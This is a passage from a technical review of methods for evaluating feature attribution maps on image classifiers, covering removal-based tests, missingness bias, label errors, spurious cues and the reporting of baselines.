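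The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class to a retrained network. If a map highlights a bird, removing those pixels may leave a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The paper's remedy, ROAD, fills each gap by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and adding noise, so the network can't easily recover the hole's outline. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this method works only for images, because it depends on neighbouring pixels being alike.

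Both tests also favour maps with large, compact regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random controls on photographs of 200 bird species, one removing scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. With half of each image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a much better explanation, although neither control uses any information about the network.

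They then smoothed real attribution maps without using the model or the image. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Such smoothing can't add information about the model, by a theorem of information theory.

That alone doesn't prove the scores are wrong. A smoothed map can contain less information and still be a better ranking, just as averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate than any one of them. The random rectangle is stronger evidence, because it contains no information that smoothing could bring out. IG maps are often speckled, so the pixels removed are scattered, and a network can partly reconstruct them from their neighbours. This may explain some of IG's poor ROAR results. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how patchy or smooth each map is alongside its score.

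### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for the distortion that a removal value causes in a network's predictions. Besides the drift towards "crossword puzzle" and "maze", they studied how this bias affects explanations from LIME, which scores regions of an image by removing them.

LIME maps were computed with eight different colours for the switched-off regions, and the top-ranked regions were compared for all 28 pairs of colours. On a ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

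They also ran a Deletion-style test on the ResNet-50, using LIME maps from that network, from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and from a vision transformer, as well as random maps. All four kinds of map changed the predictions at about the same rate. Because the test didn't distinguish the network's own maps from random ones, it can't be used to rank attribution methods for that network. When they ran the test on the vision transformer and dropped patches without replacing them, the transformer's own maps changed the predictions most and the random maps had little effect.

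Training on images with half the patches missing greatly reduced the bias in the ResNet-50. The vision transformer behaved much the same with or without this training. This is a good reason to leave patches out for transformers instead of painting over them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, also recommends this, but notes that medical imaging researchers don't yet commonly do it.

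Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that needs much less computation. In their main example, a vision transformer detects a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour is still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on covered and intact images:

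bias = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c),

where p_c is the share of covered images assigned to class c and q_c is the share of intact ones. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 80 per cent of the covered ones, the bias is about 0.19. If the shares don't change, it is 0.

MCal leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a covered image matches the original prediction for the intact one. With four classes, as in the brain scans, W and b contain 20 numbers in total, and fitting them takes a few seconds. Any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one. Because the bias grows as more of the image is covered, MCal fits a separate correction for each amount of covering, from none to 15 of every 16 patches.

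Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did on eight medical datasets, three of them image datasets. Retraining still did best on the brain scans, where it lowered the bias to 0.00067, but it left a bias of 0.027 on chest X-rays and 0.022 on images of breast tissue. Using a separate correction for each amount of covering seems to matter a great deal, since a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP maps of the corrected model were also better at picking out regions sufficient for its prediction.

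The success of such a small correction suggests that, at least in these models, the black patches mostly shift the class scores and don't destroy the information in them. The correction may be harder to repeat on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, the formula needs about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can then fit the training examples without improving predictions on new ones. The bias measure is also coarse. If a model wrongly changed as many scans from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the class totals would stay the same and the measured bias would be 0.

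Using MCal with Deletion would need a further check. MCal is trained to restore the original prediction after patches are removed at random, which usually leaves some of the decisive evidence in place, but Deletion removes the most important pixels first. If MCal still pushed the score back towards the original class, it could hide the drop the test is meant to detect.

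## Tracing a failure to the label, the model, the method or the baseline

When an attribution map looks wrong, the map alone rarely shows why. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no test to separate a model's errors from a method's, and they named the altered images used in testing as a third possible cause. In one of their examples, IG highlighted part of a leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The network may have used the leaf as a clue, or IG may have credited it by mistake. A wrong label or an unsuitable baseline can also make a map look wrong.

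A verified image set lets researchers rule out these causes one at a time, because someone has checked the label, the evidence and the network's response before anyone reads an attribution map.

### The order of the checks

1. Verify the label without looking at the prediction of the network under test.
2. Record the prediction and the class score that the map will explain.
3. Mark the decisive evidence to make a mask.
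4. Run a reliance check by changing the marked evidence and measuring the change in the score.
5. Compute maps with several baselines, chosen and written down in advance.
6. Compare each map with the mask, and score control maps the same way.
7. Assign the failure.

The mask has to come before the maps because people who have seen a map tend to mark whatever it highlights. The results then point to different causes:

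| Result | Probable source of the failure |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The label; the prediction may be right |
| The label is right, the prediction is wrong, and the map finds the evidence the network relied on | The model |
| Changing the marked evidence leaves the score unchanged | Unknown; the mask can't judge the map |
| The network relies on the evidence, and the map misses it with one baseline but finds it with another | The first baseline |
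| The network relies on the evidence, and the map misses it with every baseline tried | The method, its settings or an untried baseline |
| A control map scores as well as the real map | Unknown; the test is uninformative |

Explaining wrong predictions requires comparing their maps with maps for verified correct predictions. If half the maps for misclassified photographs highlight the background, and half the maps for correctly classified photographs do too, that pattern alone does not explain the errors. A contrastive baseline can then help show what led the network to the wrong class.

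### Checking the label

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8 per cent of the images showed none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from several classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. If a network answered "desk", this would count as an error under the original label, and a map highlighting the desk would also look like an error.

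Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, agreed on definitions and drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight. They are now rechecking the images with suggestions from AI models. In an earlier case study on difficult images, annotators accepted or incorporated the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o in about half the cases where it differed from theirs. Such suggestions are useful, but Volkov and colleagues warn that they may influence annotators. For an attribution test, they should come from models other than the one under test. The boxes are a good starting point for a mask, but they don't show what a network used.

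Label errors are especially common among the images that networks get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to estimate an overall error rate of 11.1 per cent, leaving out images the annotators were unsure about. The rate was 28 per cent among images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61 per cent among those that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels all got wrong. Only 11 per cent of this last group were correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present. A researcher who collects a network's errors to study odd maps will therefore often be studying bad labels.

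Correct predictions are safer, but a prediction can also match a wrong label. The ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, so Guo's figures imply that roughly 5 or 6 per cent of its "correct" predictions match a wrong label. Even careful annotators disagree. The new labels and an earlier relabelling agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images, so it seems wise to leave disputed images out. Other datasets also contain label errors, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across ten test sets.

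Attribution maps can't replace this check. A map for the predicted class depends only on the network, the image and the method's settings, so a wrong label on a test image has no effect on it. A wrong label on a training image can affect the network, but the map may not show it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in a set of bird and dog photographs. They compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with its wrong label. The maps' structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried.

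### Inserting faults on purpose

The flipped labels were one of four faults that Adebayo and colleagues inserted to see whether attribution maps would reveal them. Another was the misleading background mentioned earlier, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network assigned 97 per cent of the backgrounds to the animal they had been paired with, even with no animal in the image.

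This test also compared two kinds of baseline. Against a mask covering the whole background, IG had a similarity score of 0.70 and expected gradients 0.63. Against a second mask, weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, both scored 0.85. The apparent advantage of one baseline over the other therefore depended on the mask.

Given the gap Zhou and colleagues found in this test, the 97 per cent doesn't show that the network didn't use the animal when both were present. Placing a bird in front of the bamboo and checking which class the network predicted would test reliance more directly.

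For the third fault, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods, not including IG, hardly changed, so those methods can't reveal this kind of damage.

The fourth fault was a mismatch between the network and its input. The researchers compared maps for pictures of clothing from a network trained on clothing with maps for the same pictures from a network trained on handwritten digits. The IG maps had a similarity of 0.69, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about zero. Two maps can look alike even when their pixel rankings are unrelated, which is a good reason to score maps numerically instead of judging them by eye.

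In a study with 54 participants, people made little use of the attribution maps. Most of those who rejected a faulty model did so because its predicted labels were wrong. Participants had more trouble with the background fault. Most noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the model.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stronger reliance check. They trained networks on data in which a *spurious* cue, one with no real connection to the task, identified one class. In one dataset, a hospital tag appeared on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups and counted how many it now classified as "pre-puberty". The *spurious score* is the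 fraction that changed, so 90 out of 100 would be a score of 0.90.

They treated a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This leaves out the doubtful cases in between. But the score covers many images, and at 0.85 the cue does not change the prediction for 15 per cent of them, so an attribution test still needs to check reliance on each image.

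With both kinds of network available, the researchers could measure false alarms. The table shows how closely IG maps of tagged images resembled a mask of the tag:

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the score was almost the same whether or not the network used the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The measure itself may account for some of the similarity between map and mask, because the mask is empty outside the tag and a nearly empty map would match it over most of the image. Scoring a blank map as a control would have shown how large this effect is. The researchers instead compared against pairs of random noise images, which are a much easier baseline to beat.

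*Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that eye-catching features receive attribution whether or not they help with the task. It discusses a well-known case in which a photographer's watermark showed up in an attribution map of a horse picture. The watermark was specific to one class, and the case became a standard argument that attribution maps reveal what a network has learned. A network can respond to an uninformative feature, so attribution to one isn't necessarily a mistake, and the way to check is to change the feature.

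A cue that is missing from the image is even harder to find. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake can't highlight the missing patch. The researchers identified the patch as the cue by tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images.

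Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar situation by comparing maps of tag-free images from two networks, one that relied on the tag and one that was normal. They concluded that the maps would not alert a user. Their evidence is less clear, because the two networks' IG maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' own rule of thumb counts as weak. But separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and an engineer with one faulty network has no normal one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can detect unknown cues.

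Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a spurious cue, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew that such cues were possible. Participants rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they knew this and saw an explanation based on named concepts. The study did not test IG.

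A model can have good accuracy and still rely on a hidden cue because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps to propose suspicious regions, then masks those regions or suppresses the corresponding features to see whether performance changes. It seems right to use the maps to suggest cues and the interventions to confirm them.

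### A worked example

In this invented example, a test uses 200 images, each with ten coloured shapes on a plain mid-grey background. The middle shape determines the class, and the other nine are decoys. The labels and the network's predictions are correct for all 200 images. A map "finds the evidence" if it gives the middle shape more attribution than any other shape, which a random map would do about one time in ten.

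| Step | Images |
|---|---|
| Verified label and correct prediction | 200 |
| Score falls when the middle shape is painted grey | 180 |
| Set aside | 20 |
| IG finds the evidence with a black baseline | 150 of 180 |
| IG misses with black but finds it with the grey background | 24 of 30 |
| IG misses with both | 6 of 30 |

IG's success rate with the black baseline is 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent. Dividing by 200 would give 75 per cent, but it would count 20 images as IG failures even though nobody knows their correct maps. In those images, the network may have relied on a decoy or had a second source for the same information.

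In the 24 recovered images, only the baseline changed, so the black baseline caused those misses. Colour blindness is the obvious explanation. If it is correct, the middle shape should be black or very dark in most of the 24, which is easy to check. Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or present the map as the only correct one. By that standard, the 24 misses come from a poor choice of baseline, not a fault in IG.

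With only 30 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 80 per cent figure runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. That interval applies only to images with a known background, so the result does not show that the true background would fix the same share of failures elsewhere.

The test includes decoys because the grey baseline would automatically succeed if the test only measured whether the attribution fell on a shape. The decoys also differ from the background, so IG has to distinguish the middle shape from them.

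Testing the grey baseline only on the 30 failures would be a mistake, because it might also turn some of the 150 successes into failures. If it loses none of them, the total rises to 174 out of 180, or 97 per cent. If it loses 20, the total is 154, and 24 gains against 20 losses could easily be chance. It would also be a mistake to try many baselines and count an image as recovered if any of them succeeds. Five unrelated baselines, each with a one-in-ten chance of success on each image, would recover about 12 of the 30 failures by luck.

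The six remaining misses don't yet prove that IG is at fault. The sum may need more steps, the middle shape may interact with a decoy along the path, or a third baseline may work. A second method, such as DeepLIFT with the same grey baseline, can help narrow down the cause. Sarpong and Commey recommend treating a disagreement between two methods as real only after confirming that both explain the same score at the same level of detail, that their baselines match, and that neither has a large approximation error. If DeepLIFT then finds the middle shape in all six images, IG is the most likely cause of the misses. If every method misses it, the mask is worth rechecking.

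Suppose we add 40 misclassified images with verified labels. Painting the middle shape grey lowers the score of the wrongly predicted class in 36 of them, and IG with the black baseline finds the shape in 30 of those 36. The success rate is 83 per cent, the same as for the 180 correct predictions, so a missed shape isn't a sign of a wrong prediction. Without that comparison, the six misses might have seemed to explain the network's errors.

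### How many images, and which ones

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, give a practical guide to sample size. They scored 14 methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. In a demonstration on ImageNet, they first used a pilot study of 64 images to discard measures that ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. They then tested whether each method outperformed a control map of random scores for the same image. Pairing scores by image matters because some images are easier than others, and it works equally well for comparing two baselines. They also reported the share of images on which one method beat the other, because a method can have the higher average by winning by a lot on a few images while losing on the rest.

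Testing on more images from the same dataset doesn't show that a result holds on other datasets. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which takes less compute, on roughly 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images for most measures, but lost on most handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing again for each use.

Finding rare faults takes larger samples. If a shortcut appears in 1 per cent of images, a random sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of missing it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by summarising maps over meaningful parts of many images, and reports that this method can detect shortcuts present in only a small fraction of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds statistical tests over whole datasets, which most earlier analyses of shortcuts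 lacked.

Verification also favours simple images, because it requires undisputed labels, single objects, correct predictions and a clear response to one edit. A method's success rate is therefore probably higher on the images that remain than on those dropped. Researchers can partly address this by reporting how many images they dropped at each step and showing maps for a random selection of the dropped images. Researchers who start from a network's errors instead get too many wrong labels. Guo advises benchmark builders to run their selection rule on a relabelled dataset first and report how many wrongly labelled images it selects.

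The reliance check can even hide the fault under investigation. In the worked example, the researchers painted the middle shape grey. If they had painted it black, images with a black middle shape would not have changed, so they would have failed the check and been set aside. Those are the images on which a black baseline fails, so excluding them would have made that baseline look much better.

### Reporting the baseline

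Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and the third item is the baseline or baseline distribution. Their brief example of a complete report describes IG on a ResNet-50, explaining the raw score of the predicted class, with a baseline blurred by a Gaussian 30 pixels wide. The sum uses 200 steps, and its error is below 1 per cent compared with 2,000 steps. Other items cover how the map is displayed, including whether it shows signs or only absolute values, and whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomized.

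They also write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more appropriate. This is too strong, since black is a good choice when the true background is black, and blurred and mean images also have blind spots.

Since "zero" can mean black or grey, a study should give the baseline's colour on the original pixel scale and the network's score for that baseline. For a baseline distribution, it should state where the images came from, how many the researchers drew and how much the map changes with a new draw. It should also list every baseline the researchers tried and state whether they chose the main one before seeing the maps. It should report the removal value separately, even if it is the same colour as the baseline.

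The checklist has no separate item for how researchers selected the images or verified the labels. Both belong in the report, because without them readers can't tell whether a success rate of 83 per cent is due to the method or to the images that passed the checks.
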